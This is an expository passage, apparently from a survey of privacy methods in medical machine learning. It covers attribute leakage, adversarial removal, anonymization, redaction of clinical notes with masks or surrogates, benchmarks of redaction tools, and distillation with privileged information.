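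More recent studies have found similar leaks in other kinds of records. Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, used health records that follow patients over time to predict sex (AUROC up to 0.851), age as one of two groups (0.869) and race (0.810). *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examined hospital summaries written by language models. The summaries rarely mentioned race, but a simple attack based on word frequencies still predicted demographic attributes better than chance. The likely clues were patients' other illnesses, medications and social circumstances, which could remain in the summaries even after developers had reduced the leak from the model's internal representations.

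### Training a network to remove an attribute

Developers can try to remove these clues by training a network to discard them. In adversarial removal, an encoder turns each record into a list of numbers. One network uses the numbers to make a clinical prediction, while another, the adversary, tries to recover the sensitive attribute from them. The adversary's training reduces its own error. The encoder and the clinical network train together to make the following quantity as small as possible:

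clinical error − ω × adversary's error.

*Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* describes a method for training an encoder on ultrasound scans of the heart. The encoder learns to produce numbers that are useful for the clinical prediction but unhelpful to two adversaries, one that predicts sex and another that predicts race. At each training step, the adversaries calculate how the encoder should change to make these attributes easier to predict. A gradient reversal layer then flips the sign, so the encoder changes in the opposite direction. The weight ω (omega) sets the balance between the two aims. The researchers tried weights from 0, which turns the adversaries' influence off, to 1.

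Removing all information about a patient's group from the encoder's output must reduce accuracy if the average risk differs between groups. Predictions based on that output would have the same average in every group, so they could not match the true risks.

*Privacy-Preserving AI Protects Sensitive Information in ECG Data* (HospiMedica, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Kansas used adversarial removal on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their model, PP-VAE, is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recording into a short code and learns to rebuild the recording from it. The adversarial part of the training discourages codes that reveal demographic attributes. The researchers used the model to predict how well the heart pumps, whether its main chamber has thickened, and whether the patient will die within five years.

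The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. In the university's announcement, *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms* (Lynch, 2026), lead researcher Fairuz Shadmani Shishir says the model performs competitively with others while revealing less biometric information. The announcement gives no figures for attribute recovery or clinical accuracy, before or after removal, so readers can't tell from it how much an attacker could still learn. Strong evidence would require tests with several new attackers, because the encoder learns to defeat only the adversary it is trained against.

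*TIBECG* (Chen and Seita, 2026) does give before-and-after figures for ECGs, although its method has no adversary. In its setup, a device must send its recording to a company's diagnostic model in the cloud. The device would first pass the recording through a network that compresses it into fewer time steps and then rebuilds it. Chen and Seita trained this network only to keep the diagnostic model's nine scores unchanged, without using anyone's age or sex. They tested it on 6,386 hospital recordings, treating each of the 12 leads (electrical views of the heart) separately. The table gives the median across leads.

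| What the company receives | F1 for diagnosis | AUROC for sex | Average error in predicted age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.674 | 0.792 | 11.1 years |
| Processed recording | 0.648 | 0.744 | 12.0 years |
| Nine diagnosis scores only | 0.674 | 0.673 | 13.9 years |

Processing reduced the F1 score by about 4% and made sex only slightly harder to predict. In three of the leads, the AUROC for sex stayed above 0.81. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers used the same test data to choose the amount of compression for each lead. The strongest compression they tried removed about 80% of the difference between the AUROC for predicting sex from the original recording and from the diagnosis scores, but F1 fell to 74% of its original value.

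The diagnosis scores alone predicted sex better than chance, probably because heart conditions are not equally common in men and women. The attacker used on the scores was a much simpler network than the one used on recordings, so a stronger attacker might have inferred more from them. Running the diagnostic model on the device and sending only its scores would still have revealed less than sending the processed recording, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. But Chen and Seita's method is for companies that keep the model on their own servers.

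Removing an attribute also does not hide who was in the training data. Askari and Golnari trained sets of 200 disease classifiers on chest X-ray embeddings, giving each classifier a random half of the patients, and tried to infer which patients each was trained on. For neural network classifiers using RAD-DINO, this attack had an AUROC of 0.907 before they erased sex, race and age, and 0.913 afterwards. Erasing them lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.01 with RAD-DINO and 0.02 with BiomedCLIP.

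A simpler classifier did reduce the membership leak. With a linear classifier on the original RAD-DINO embeddings, the attack's AUROC was only 0.694, and the classifier diagnosed disease just as well. Stopping the neural network's training after 5 passes through the data instead of 30 had the same effect. Patients whose sex, race or age was easier to read from their X-rays were not more vulnerable to the attack. The patients most vulnerable to it tended to have unusual findings.

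### Blurring fields and dropping rare records

A hospital can also make fields less precise instead of deleting them, and drop the records that still stand out. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) tested this on 100,000 diagnosis records from a Korean hospital. The researchers deleted patient numbers, grouped ages into ten-year bands and replaced detailed diagnosis codes with broader categories. They kept sex as a field.

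The researchers suppressed whole records rather than particular fields, dropping any record that shared its combination of identifying details with fewer than four others. This produces k-anonymity with k = 5, meaning that at least five records share every remaining combination. In the main analysis, the identifying details were sex and diagnosis. When the researchers added details such as the quarter of admission, they had to drop 56% to 66% of the records. This kind of suppression disproportionately removes patients with rare conditions, which could make a model less useful for them.

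Membership inference attacks on the hospital's model did little better than chance even with ordinary training (AUROC 0.50 to 0.52), so DP-SGD had almost no measured leak to reduce. DP-SGD did stop an attack that copied the model by training a student on its predictions. The correlation between the student's predictions and the model's fell from 0.9999 to about zero. Copying the model threatens the hospital's ownership of it but does not by itself expose a patient.

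Training with DP-SGD at an ε of about 2.5 greatly reduced the model's AUROC, from 0.975 to 0.729. The private model still classified 95% of cases correctly, and predictive accuracy was sustained according to the study's abstract. But a model that always predicted the more common outcome would be equally accurate if the other outcome occurred in 5% of cases. The copying test also suggests that the private model had become less informative. The student's predictions differed from the private model's by only 0.002 on average but were not correlated with them. This can happen if the private model gives nearly everyone almost the same prediction, so there is little variation for the student to copy.

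The study provides evidence about re-identification, participation and copying, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could recover removed details, such as a patient's exact age or diagnosis, from the remaining data.

### Why neighbouring values must go too

Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026), in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, calculate how much else must be removed to hide one value in a series. As a medical example of their general theory, suppose a patient's record shows whether her depression was active in each month from January to December. Active and inactive months are equally common, and each month has a 90% chance of matching the month before. She asks the hospital to delete January's entry.

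If February stays in the record, an attacker can guess that January was the same and be right 90% of the time. If February is deleted too, the attacker can guess from March, which matches January if the state stayed the same twice or changed twice. The chance of that is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Guessing from April would be right 76% of the time, from May 70% and from June 66%.

Massny and colleagues measure the leak by comparing how likely the released data would be under different hidden values:

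leakage = log of the largest possible value of Pr(released data | hidden value is x) / Pr(released data | hidden value is x′).

This has the same form as differential privacy, but it compares two possible values of the hidden fact instead of two datasets. Releasing February gives a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Suppose the patient accepts a ratio of at most 2, which limits an attacker who starts with even odds to 67% certainty. The hospital must then also delete February through May, but it can release June onwards. Once June is known, later months add nothing about January, because each month depends only on the one before. Massny and colleagues measure utility as the expected share of the other values that the hospital can release, which here is 7 of 11 months, or 64%.

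The hospital can sometimes release more if one state is more revealing than the other. Suppose an illness flares up in 1% of months that follow a quiet month and 20% of months that follow a flare. A flare in February is 20 times as likely after a flare in January as after a quiet January, so the hospital must always delete it. A quiet February reveals much less, because its probability is 80% after a flare and 99% after a quiet month.

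However, if the hospital deletes only flares, a blank in February reveals a flare, so the hospital also has to delete some quiet months at random. If February is the only other month in the record, deleting about 15% of quiet Februaries is enough. A blank then appears 32% of the time after a flare in January and 16% of the time after a quiet January, which keeps the ratio at 2.

In a longer record, what the hospital reveals about one month affects how much it can safely reveal about later ones. Massny and colleagues prove that the hospital can find the best policy by working through the series in order. At each value, the hospital chooses between using more of the permitted leakage to release that value and saving it for later ones.

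The proof assumes that each value has two possible states, depends directly only on the one before, and follows probabilities that everyone knows. It also measures how many values the hospital keeps, rather than how accurate a model trained on them would be. Most medical data have more complicated correlations. In a chest X-ray, for example, most parts of the image reveal race, so deleting them all could leave too little for a diagnosis.

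## What is lost when clinical notes are redacted?

Removing names, dates and other identifiers from clinical notes usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, if at all, because a diagnosis seldom depends on them. Accuracy falls more when the redaction software also removes medical words by mistake, or when the model's task is to find identifiers. The gain in privacy is harder to measure. Even good software misses some identifiers, and the medical history left in a note can sometimes identify the patient.

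### Finding and replacing identifiers

De-identification software first finds the identifiers, usually with a language model that has learned from notes in which people marked every name, date and place. It then deletes each identifier, masks it with a tag, or replaces it with a surrogate, which is a realistic but false value. Here is an invented sentence in each form:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
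| Original | Ellen Marsh came to Northgate Hospital on 3 March with a Colles fracture. |
| Deleted | came to on with a Colles fracture. |
| Masked | [PATIENT] came to [HOSPITAL] on [DATE] with a Colles fracture. |
| Surrogates | Joan Pell came to Westbrook Hospital on 12 March with a Colles fracture. |

Colles was a surgeon, but here his name is part of a diagnosis (a type of broken wrist), so the software should keep it. Some systems delete every sentence that contains an identifier, which in this example would also delete the diagnosis.

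Good surrogates keep as much of the original meaning as they safely can. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) describes a Swedish system that replaces a woman's name with another woman's name, a clinic with another clinic, and a Stockholm street with another Stockholm street. It also moves dates by a week or two. The results are not always plausible. In one example, a patient goes skiing in a place that anyone who knows Swedish geography would find unlikely.

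In principle, surrogates should make better training data than masks. A model trained on masked notes learns from sentences full of tags, which don't appear in a hospital's real notes, whereas surrogates keep the text in its natural form. Surrogates also help to hide the identifiers that the software misses. If it misses "Ellen Marsh" in a masked note, the name stands out among the tags as real, but in a note full of false names the reader can't easily tell which one is genuine.

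### The two routes under US law

The US health privacy rule, HIPAA, provides two methods of de-identification, as Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*. Under the first, called safe harbor, a hospital removes 18 listed types of identifier, including names, street addresses, dates other than the year, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, fingerprints, photographs of the face, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains.

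Under the second method, expert determination, someone with suitable statistical training examines the data and documents why the risk of identifying a patient is very small. This takes more work, but the hospital can keep details that safe harbor would remove, such as exact admission dates, if the expert finds the risk acceptable.

Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that de-identified notes still count as personal data in the UK and the EU. Data falls outside the law only if it is unlikely that anyone could identify a patient by any means they might reasonably use.

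### Accuracy after masking

Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, compared seven ways of altering English clinical text. They trained language models on the altered text and tested them on the original text, much as a hospital might apply a model trained elsewhere on redacted notes to its own unredacted notes. The six datasets covered five kinds of task, such as finding drugs in discharge summaries, classifying whether a patient smokes, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

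Masking identifiers changed the scores by between −1.2% and +1.6%. The only statistically significant change was an improvement, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suggest that differences in the models' random starting weights may explain such gains. Two of the datasets were also an easier test, because the software had few real identifiers to remove. Their sentences came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records in which masks had already replaced the identifiers.

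Masking every number, including ages and dates, lowered the scores by at most 0.6% on five datasets. On the sixth, where the model had to find medication details, the score fell by 5.1% because many of the answers were doses.

Techniques that changed more of the text lowered scores much more. Replacing all ordinary words except very common ones, such as "the", with synonyms lowered scores by 8% to 22%. Merging the documents of four patients into one lowered them by 7% to 37%, partly because this left fewer documents to train on.

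The researchers also tested whether an attacker who already had 3,500 original records could match each altered document to its source by counting shared words. After masking, the attacker found the right original every time. Replacing words with synonyms did not prevent this. Only merging documents did, and even with four patients per document, the attacker's best match was correct in 28% of cases. This scenario is extreme, since an attacker with the originals has little left to learn from the notes, but it shows how distinctive a note remains without its identifiers.

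### Accuracy after replacement with surrogates

Vakili and colleagues tested surrogates, which Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues did not, using Swedish records from the Karolinska University Hospital. They used surrogates in both pretraining, where a language model learns general patterns from a large body of text (here about 2.8 billion words of clinical notes), and fine-tuning, where it learns a specific task from labelled examples. They prepared the fine-tuning data with two versions of the software, one slightly better at finding identifiers, and trained 300 models in all. The table gives the average F1 scores.

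| Task | Real text at both stages | Surrogates at both stages, weaker software | Surrogates at both stages, stronger software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find diagnoses and label how certain they are | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Find diagnoses, findings, body parts and drugs | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.853 |
| Assign groups of diagnosis codes | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Classify how certain a note's diagnoses are | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.733 |
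| Detect harm caused by a drug | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.205 |

No model trained only on real text did significantly better than one trained only on surrogates. The largest drop, from 0.686 to 0.639 F1 on the first task, came from pretraining a model on real text and fine-tuning it on surrogates from the weaker software.

However, the models trained on surrogate text were also tested on surrogate text. The results therefore suggest that surrogates preserve what a model needs to learn these tasks, but not that a model trained on them would work equally well on a hospital's real notes.

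Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. Vakili and colleagues cite an early study by Yeniterzi and colleagues in which F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.728 when a model trained on surrogates was tested on real text. They also cite a study by Berg and colleagues in which recall fell from 85% to 50%, mainly because the model missed real locations, clinics and full dates.

In both studies, the model's task was to find identifiers. Surrogates should do the most harm in this task because they replace the words the model has to learn to recognize, and false names and dates are probably more uniform than the ones doctors write. A model that looks for diagnoses does not have to recognize those words. The two results are therefore a warning to hospitals that want to train redaction software on another hospital's surrogates, but they are much weaker evidence about clinical models.

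### Are surrogates better than masks?

Vakili and colleagues describe another study in which Berg and colleagues compared surrogates directly with masks. Berg's team trained models to find clinical terms in Swedish notes after altering the identifiers in four ways. Surrogates reduced accuracy least overall, while deleting whole sentences reduced it more. The models were older statistical ones, and newer models seem less affected by the choice of method.

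In a study of opioid addiction, Osborne and colleagues fine-tuned a more recent language model on 3,295 notes from 59 patients in Alabama. Its F1 for finding clinical terms was 0.723 with the original text, 0.730 with masks and 0.723 with surrogates. The model also classified whether each condition belonged to the patient or to someone else, such as a relative, which false names might make harder. F1 on this task was 0.914 with the original text, 0.936 with masks and 0.918 with surrogates. None of these differences was statistically significant.

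Older software was more fragile. One program searched notes for genetic markers of cancer, including the oestrogen receptor, which American doctors abbreviate to ER. When a surrogate name replaced the hospital's name in "UAB ER", the program counted "ER", which here meant emergency room, as the receptor. Redaction changed the program's results in only 5 of 144 documents.

Masks might do more harm in pretraining, where a model reads far more text. Landes, Chaise and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025), using the two million notes in MIMIC-III, where masks make up about 6% of the text. They made a second copy of the notes with surrogates in place of the masks, and pretrained four language models on each copy. The models trained on the masked copy learned to reproduce the masks. When the researchers blanked out the name after "Dr."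 in a note, one of these models filled the gap with an asterisk, while the same model trained on surrogates suggested "Jones".

This made little difference to the models' later performance. The researchers fine-tuned each model to find identifiers in a different set of notes, then averaged its F1 scores across the types of identifier.

| Model | Pretrained on masks | Pretrained on surrogates |
|---|---|---|
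| RoBERTa, base | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| RoBERTa, large | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 97.7 | 98.0 |

RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, did slightly better with masks, while XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on many languages, did slightly better with surrogates. Landes and colleagues suggest that XLM-RoBERTa benefited from the foreign names in its training text. The quality of the surrogates may also have mattered. For example, the researchers replaced each masked date with a random one between 2010 and 2022, so the dates in a note no longer formed a sensible sequence. They tested the models only on finding identifiers, so the experiment does not establish whether masks in pretraining affect how well a model finds diagnoses or predicts outcomes.

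### How well redaction software works

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent medical test. Two clinicians marked each of 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford hospitals, and the researchers compared nine automated tools with the agreed answers. The records contained about 480,000 words, of which 17,496 were identifying.

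| Who or what redacted the records | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician, compared with a more senior one | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, given five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

Microsoft's service had the highest F1 score of the tools. Its figures imply that it missed about 875 identifying words and wrongly removed about 1,300 others, or 0.3% of the harmless text.

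Llama-3-8B, a small language model, found more identifiers than the clinician but badly damaged the records. Its precision was 7.7%, so only about 1 in 13 of the words it removed was identifying, which implies that it removed nearly half of all the words in the collection. Kuo and colleagues found diagnoses and symptoms among the removed words. A hospital that judged redaction software by recall alone would have chosen this model. Another small model, Gemma-7b, added false information, including an injury that the patient never had.

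Over-redaction is a particular problem in specialties that name conditions after people. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general pathology reports but only 0.672 on X-ray reports about bones and joints, which have a looser format and contain fracture names like "Colles". Replacing names with surrogates, which are realistic fake names, can make such mistakes harder to notice. A reader can see that a word is missing if "Colles" is masked, but might not notice if it is replaced with "Jones", which changes the injury to a fracture of a bone in the foot.

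Redaction software may also need training on a hospital's own records. One tool, AnonCAT, at first found only 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognize the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. After fine-tuning on 365 local records, it found 99% of them, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%.

Nearly all the names in the Oxford records belonged to staff. Only 31 were patient names, so the study provides little evidence about how often software misses these, the names that matter most. Kuo and colleagues ran the tools between April and June 2024, and newer models may do better.

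Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, tested more recent models on 200 documents of many kinds, of which only 16 were medical. They divided sensitive details into mandatory ones, which a tool must always remove, and contextual ones, which may or may not be sensitive depending on who will read the document. Their measure, the R-Score, is

R-Score = mandatory details covered / (number of mandatory details + penalties).

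Tools are penalized for removing harmless text and for cutting contextual details imprecisely. A tool that covers eight of ten mandatory details and makes two small cuts in harmless text would score 8/12, or 0.67.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score, 0.71 across all documents and 0.84 on the medical ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.66 on both. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a much smaller model, scored 0.74 on the medical documents. A small model may suit a hospital better because it can run on the hospital's own computers, so the unredacted notes never have to leave the building.

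People without medical training scored 0.64 on excerpts from the medical documents. Across all the document types they saw, they removed 89% of mandatory details but only 48% of contextual ones, and they often disagreed about the contextual ones. So some of the remaining errors may come from disagreement about what is sensitive, which better software cannot resolve.

### Removing facts instead of identifiers

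A patient may want to hide a psychiatric history, which is harder to hide than a name because drugs, referrals and other details in the note can point to it. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested this kind of redaction on 514 student essays, company emails and government emails, none of them medical. The researchers listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the texts and marked which ones each text's privacy policy prohibited. A separate language model then judged which statements a reader could still infer after redaction.

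Masking words removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive statements, depending on the model that did the masking, and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Having a model rewrite the text removed more. GPT-5-mini removed the most, 81%, when it rewrote each text twice, but it kept only 38% of the harmless statements. If clinical notes behave similarly, hiding a sensitive attribute in them would remove far more medical content than hiding a name. That would fit with Adam and colleagues' finding that models could still infer race after the researchers deleted every explicit mention of it.

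### What the missed identifiers reveal

Suppose a hospital releases 100,000 notes with five identifiers each, and its redaction software has a recall of 99%. The software finds 495,000 of the 500,000 identifiers and misses 5,000. If the misses are independent, they are spread over about 4,900 notes.

In *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, software left 147 of 12,472 identifiers (1.2%) in the records. Running it again on its own output reduced the number to 41. Most of these were fragments, such as a first name without a surname.

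If the hospital in the example uses masks, anyone who reads the notes can recognize all 5,000 missed identifiers as real. With surrogates, the 5,000 are mixed with 495,000 false ones. Earlier research that Osborne and colleagues cite found that human readers failed to spot about 70% of missed identifiers when surrogates were used, so readers might find around 1,500 here. An attacker using machine learning could expose about two-thirds of the 5,000, or 3,300.

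How the software chooses surrogates also affects the risk. Most systems use the same false name for a patient throughout a note so that the text makes sense. If the software changes five of six mentions of Ellen Marsh to Joan Pell but misses the sixth, the name that appears only once is probably the real one.

Osborne and colleagues propose a system that, at each mention of a name, either repeats the last false name or picks a new one, with equal probability. A real name that the software misses is then one of several in the note, and some false names appear more often. The researchers simulated this on 3,617 long hospital notes, half of which contained more than 200 names, phone numbers or other critical identifiers. When the software missed one identifier in 1,000, a real one stood out in 27.1% of notes if each identifier always had the same replacement, but in 0.1% with the new system.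 The patient's name keeps changing under the new system, which makes a note confusing to read. The system did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a fine-tuned language model.

A missed identifier does not necessarily identify anyone. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports* tested redaction software on British reports of side effects from medicines. The software missed at least part of a name in 13 of the 71 reports that contained names. Experts judged that one of these errors identified a person directly and two might do so indirectly. The other ten, which included initials and parts of names, would not have identified anyone.

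Conversely, a note can identify a patient even if the redaction software misses nothing. Ford and colleagues give the examples of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift and one who left prison on a particular date. An attacker would have to know such a fact already or find it elsewhere, and could usually identify only one patient at a time. Ford and colleagues consider the risk very low when researchers can use the notes only inside a secure system that controls access.

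A model cannot memorize names that were redacted from its training notes, but membership inference may still work on the rest of each note. Vakili and colleagues point out that researchers have no reliable way to measure how much surrogates reduce this risk, because the usual tests work poorly on models trained on notes that contain them.

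## How can distillation make up for features that a patient withholds?

Distillation can recover only part of the accuracy lost when a patient withholds a feature. The student model never receives the feature, so it can't do better than the best possible predictor that uses only what the patient discloses. A good teacher can bring the student closer to that predictor when there are few patients to train on. How much this helps depends on which features the teacher receives and what it was trained on.

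### From privileged information to generalized distillation

In ordinary training, each case consists of some features and an outcome. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) developed a form of training in which each case also comes with privileged information. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts before an operation how the patient will be doing three months later. The privileged information is what happened during and after the surgery, which the hospital knows for earlier patients but can't know for a new one. It may explain why some earlier patients did badly.

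Vashist and Vapnik's method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. Some training cases end up on the wrong side of the boundary, and a "slack" value measures how far. SVM+ estimates these values from the privileged information. For example, if the records show that a patient did badly because of an infection after surgery, her case need not distort a boundary based on what doctors knew before the operation.

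*On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out conditions under which information available only during training makes learning much faster. For example, if the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases, 1,000 cases can achieve what would otherwise take a million.

*Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combines this idea with distillation, which works with any type of model. In this method, called generalized distillation, the teacher learns from the privileged information and the student learns from the ordinary features.

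### The training objective

The student's training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σᵢ [(1 − λ) · ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · ℓ(sᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

Here n is the number of training patients, and Σᵢ sums over them. For patient i, xᵢ is the disclosed features, f(xᵢ) the student's prediction, yᵢ the true outcome and sᵢ the teacher's prediction. The loss ℓ measures how far apart two values are. The imitation parameter λ (lambda) sets the weight given to the teacher's predictions. At λ = 0 the student learns only from true outcomes, as in ordinary training, and at λ = 1 it learns only from the teacher.

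With squared error as the loss, this is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − λ)yᵢ + λsᵢ. If a patient's true dose was 40 mg and the teacher predicts 30 mg, the target at λ = 0.5 is 35 mg.

Celik and colleagues say that λ controls the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. But a new patient discloses the same features whatever λ is, so for her λ affects only accuracy. It could matter more to the patients whose records trained the teacher, because it determines how closely the student copies the teacher.

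In classification, developers can also adjust the temperature, T. A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the teacher's scores by a T above 1 before the conversion moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Suppose a teacher's scores favour cancer by 4 points for one patient and by 8 for another. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2% and 99.97%, so the student trains on almost the same value for both patients. At T = 4 they are 73% and 88%, a much larger difference.

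A model that predicts a dose has no such conversion, so dividing by T only shrinks the targets. Celik and colleagues leave temperature out of their version because, they point out, a temperature of 50 would pull predictions towards zero. A teacher's prediction of 35 mg a week would become a target of 0.7 mg, and if the true dose was also 35 mg, the blended target at λ = 0.5 would be about 18 mg. The student would learn to predict doses that are far too low.

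### The limit on any student

Privileged information changes how a model learns, but not what it can use once a clinic adopts it, as Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, put it. For squared error, the best predictor built on the disclosed features X is E[Y | X], so the error of any student f has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

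The first part is the error of the best predictor. Withholding a field increases this error by the unavoidable loss described earlier. Distillation can reduce only the second part, which is the gap between the student and the best predictor. This gap arises because the student learns from limited data or has a restricted form.

Distillation can make up for withheld features because a teacher's predictions are less noisy than outcomes. In the earlier example of two groups with heart attack risks of 10% and 20%, the best prediction without knowing a patient's group is 15% for everyone. A model that estimates this average from the outcomes of 100 patients, each recorded as 0 or 1, will typically be off by about 3.6 percentage points. A perfect teacher that has the group as a feature predicts 10% or 20% for each patient, and the average of 100 such predictions will typically be off by only 0.5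 points. The student still lacks this feature, so its Brier score improves by only about 1%.

This reduction in noise follows from the law of total variance, according to *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024). The best teacher is the one whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities, which is not always the most accurate one, according to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026). A teacher can classify nearly every patient correctly and still be overconfident. If its predictions are all close to 0 or 1, they are about as noisy as the outcomes. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that students became more accurate when their teachers' predictions were closer to the true probabilities.

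### A worked example

Suppose the outcome is a linear function of ten disclosed features, plus one withheld feature, plus noise. The features and the noise are all independent, with a variance of 1. Developers fit a linear model to 100 patients and test it on new outcomes for patients with the same features, which statisticians call a fixed design. The expected squared error is

2 + v × 10/100.

The 2 is the combined variance of the withheld feature and the noise, neither of which the model can predict. The rest is the error from estimating ten coefficients from 100 patients. Here v is the variance of the training targets around the true linear function. It is 2 for true outcomes and 1 for a perfect teacher's predictions, because those predictions include the withheld feature but not the noise.

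| Model | Features it uses | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 disclosed | 2.2 |
| Student of a perfect teacher | 10 disclosed | 2.1 |
| Best possible predictor without the withheld feature | 10 disclosed | 2.0 |
| Perfect teacher | All 11 | 1.0 |

Learning from the teacher halves the extra error caused by limited data, but this closes only a twelfth of the gap in error between ordinary training and the teacher. The benefit also shrinks sharply as the number of patients grows. Compared with ordinary training, distillation lowers the student's error from 3.0 to 2.5 with 20 patients, but only from 2.02 to 2.01 with 1,000.

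A real teacher is unlikely to be perfect. If it learned from the same 100 patients by least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear model, a student that only imitated it would be identical to the ordinary model. The teacher's predictions differ from the true outcomes by its errors on the training patients, and least squares makes those errors uncorrelated with every feature the teacher uses. The student would therefore have the same coefficients whether it was fitted to the predictions or to the outcomes.

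The teacher needs some other source of knowledge, such as additional patients whose outcomes nobody knows. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, analyse this case for linear models. The teacher learns from n patients with known outcomes and then makes predictions for those patients and m others, and the student imitates all of these predictions. Apart from a small remainder, the student's error above the best possible is

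d·r / (n − d − k − 1) + d·w / (n + m − d − 1).

Here d is the number of disclosed features and k the number of privileged ones. The privileged features explain w of the variance in outcomes, and the teacher leaves r unexplained. In the example, d is 10 and k, w and r are each 1. With 100 known outcomes and 900 additional patients, the student's total error is about 2.12. Ordinary training gives 2.22, slightly more than in the table because this formula applies to new patients with new features.

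The teacher could also learn from another hospital's patients. But if the developers can get those patients' disclosed features and outcomes, they can train an ordinary model on them directly, which would work better in this example. Distillation makes more sense if the other hospital will share its teacher but not its records.

### When the teacher sees only the withheld feature

In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' original version, the teacher receives only the privileged information. This can harm the student when the withheld feature is independent of the disclosed ones. In the worked example, such a teacher's best prediction is the withheld feature itself, which is unrelated to the student's inputs. The blended target contains only a fraction 1 − λ of the true linear function, so imitation shrinks the student's coefficients by that factor on average.

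At λ = 0.5 the student's coefficients are half as large as they should be, so its predictions all move towards the average. If the disclosed features account for a variance of 4 in the outcome, the expected error rises to about 3.1, compared with 2.2 for ordinary training. At λ = 1 the expected error is 6.1, slightly worse than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained models to rank search results on three public datasets, with the most predictive features as privileged information. A teacher given only those features improved the student's ranking score by 7.7% on one dataset but worsened it by 5.4% and 15.0% on the others. Teachers given all the features improved it on all three, by 3.7% to 9.5%.

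It is unclear which kind of teacher Celik and colleagues used for warfarin. In their example of a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, the teacher uses every feature, but in their formula it uses only the redacted ones. If they followed the formula, their students could benefit only to the extent that the redacted and disclosed features were related.

### Experiments with artificial data

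Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested generalized distillation on four artificial problems. For each, they trained a student on 50 features from each of 200 cases to sort new cases into two classes. They set λ to 1, so the student learned only by imitating the teacher.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary training | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, when noise has made some labels wrong | 96% | 88% | 95% |
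| The same features without measurement error | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that determine the class | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three such features, chosen separately for each case | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The second problem shows how noisy features limit any student. The measurement errors are as large as the features' own variation, so no model using the noisy features could be right more than 75% of the time, compared with the teacher's 90%. The student's gain of two points was not statistically significant.

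The student did almost as well as the teacher in the first and third problems, but the teacher's information in these problems was not really hidden. In the first, the distance from the boundary was a weighted sum of the student's own 50 features, and in the third, the three decisive features were among those 50. The teacher helped the student find a pattern that is hard to find in 200 cases. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which the data contain the privileged information in principle but the model cannot extract it. These results are less encouraging than they look for a patient who wants to hide a fact, because anyone who knew the pattern could work out the teacher's information from the disclosed features.

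The advantage also disappears as the training data grow. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with more cases. The student stayed at 95%, while ordinary training rose from 87% with 200 cases to 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000.

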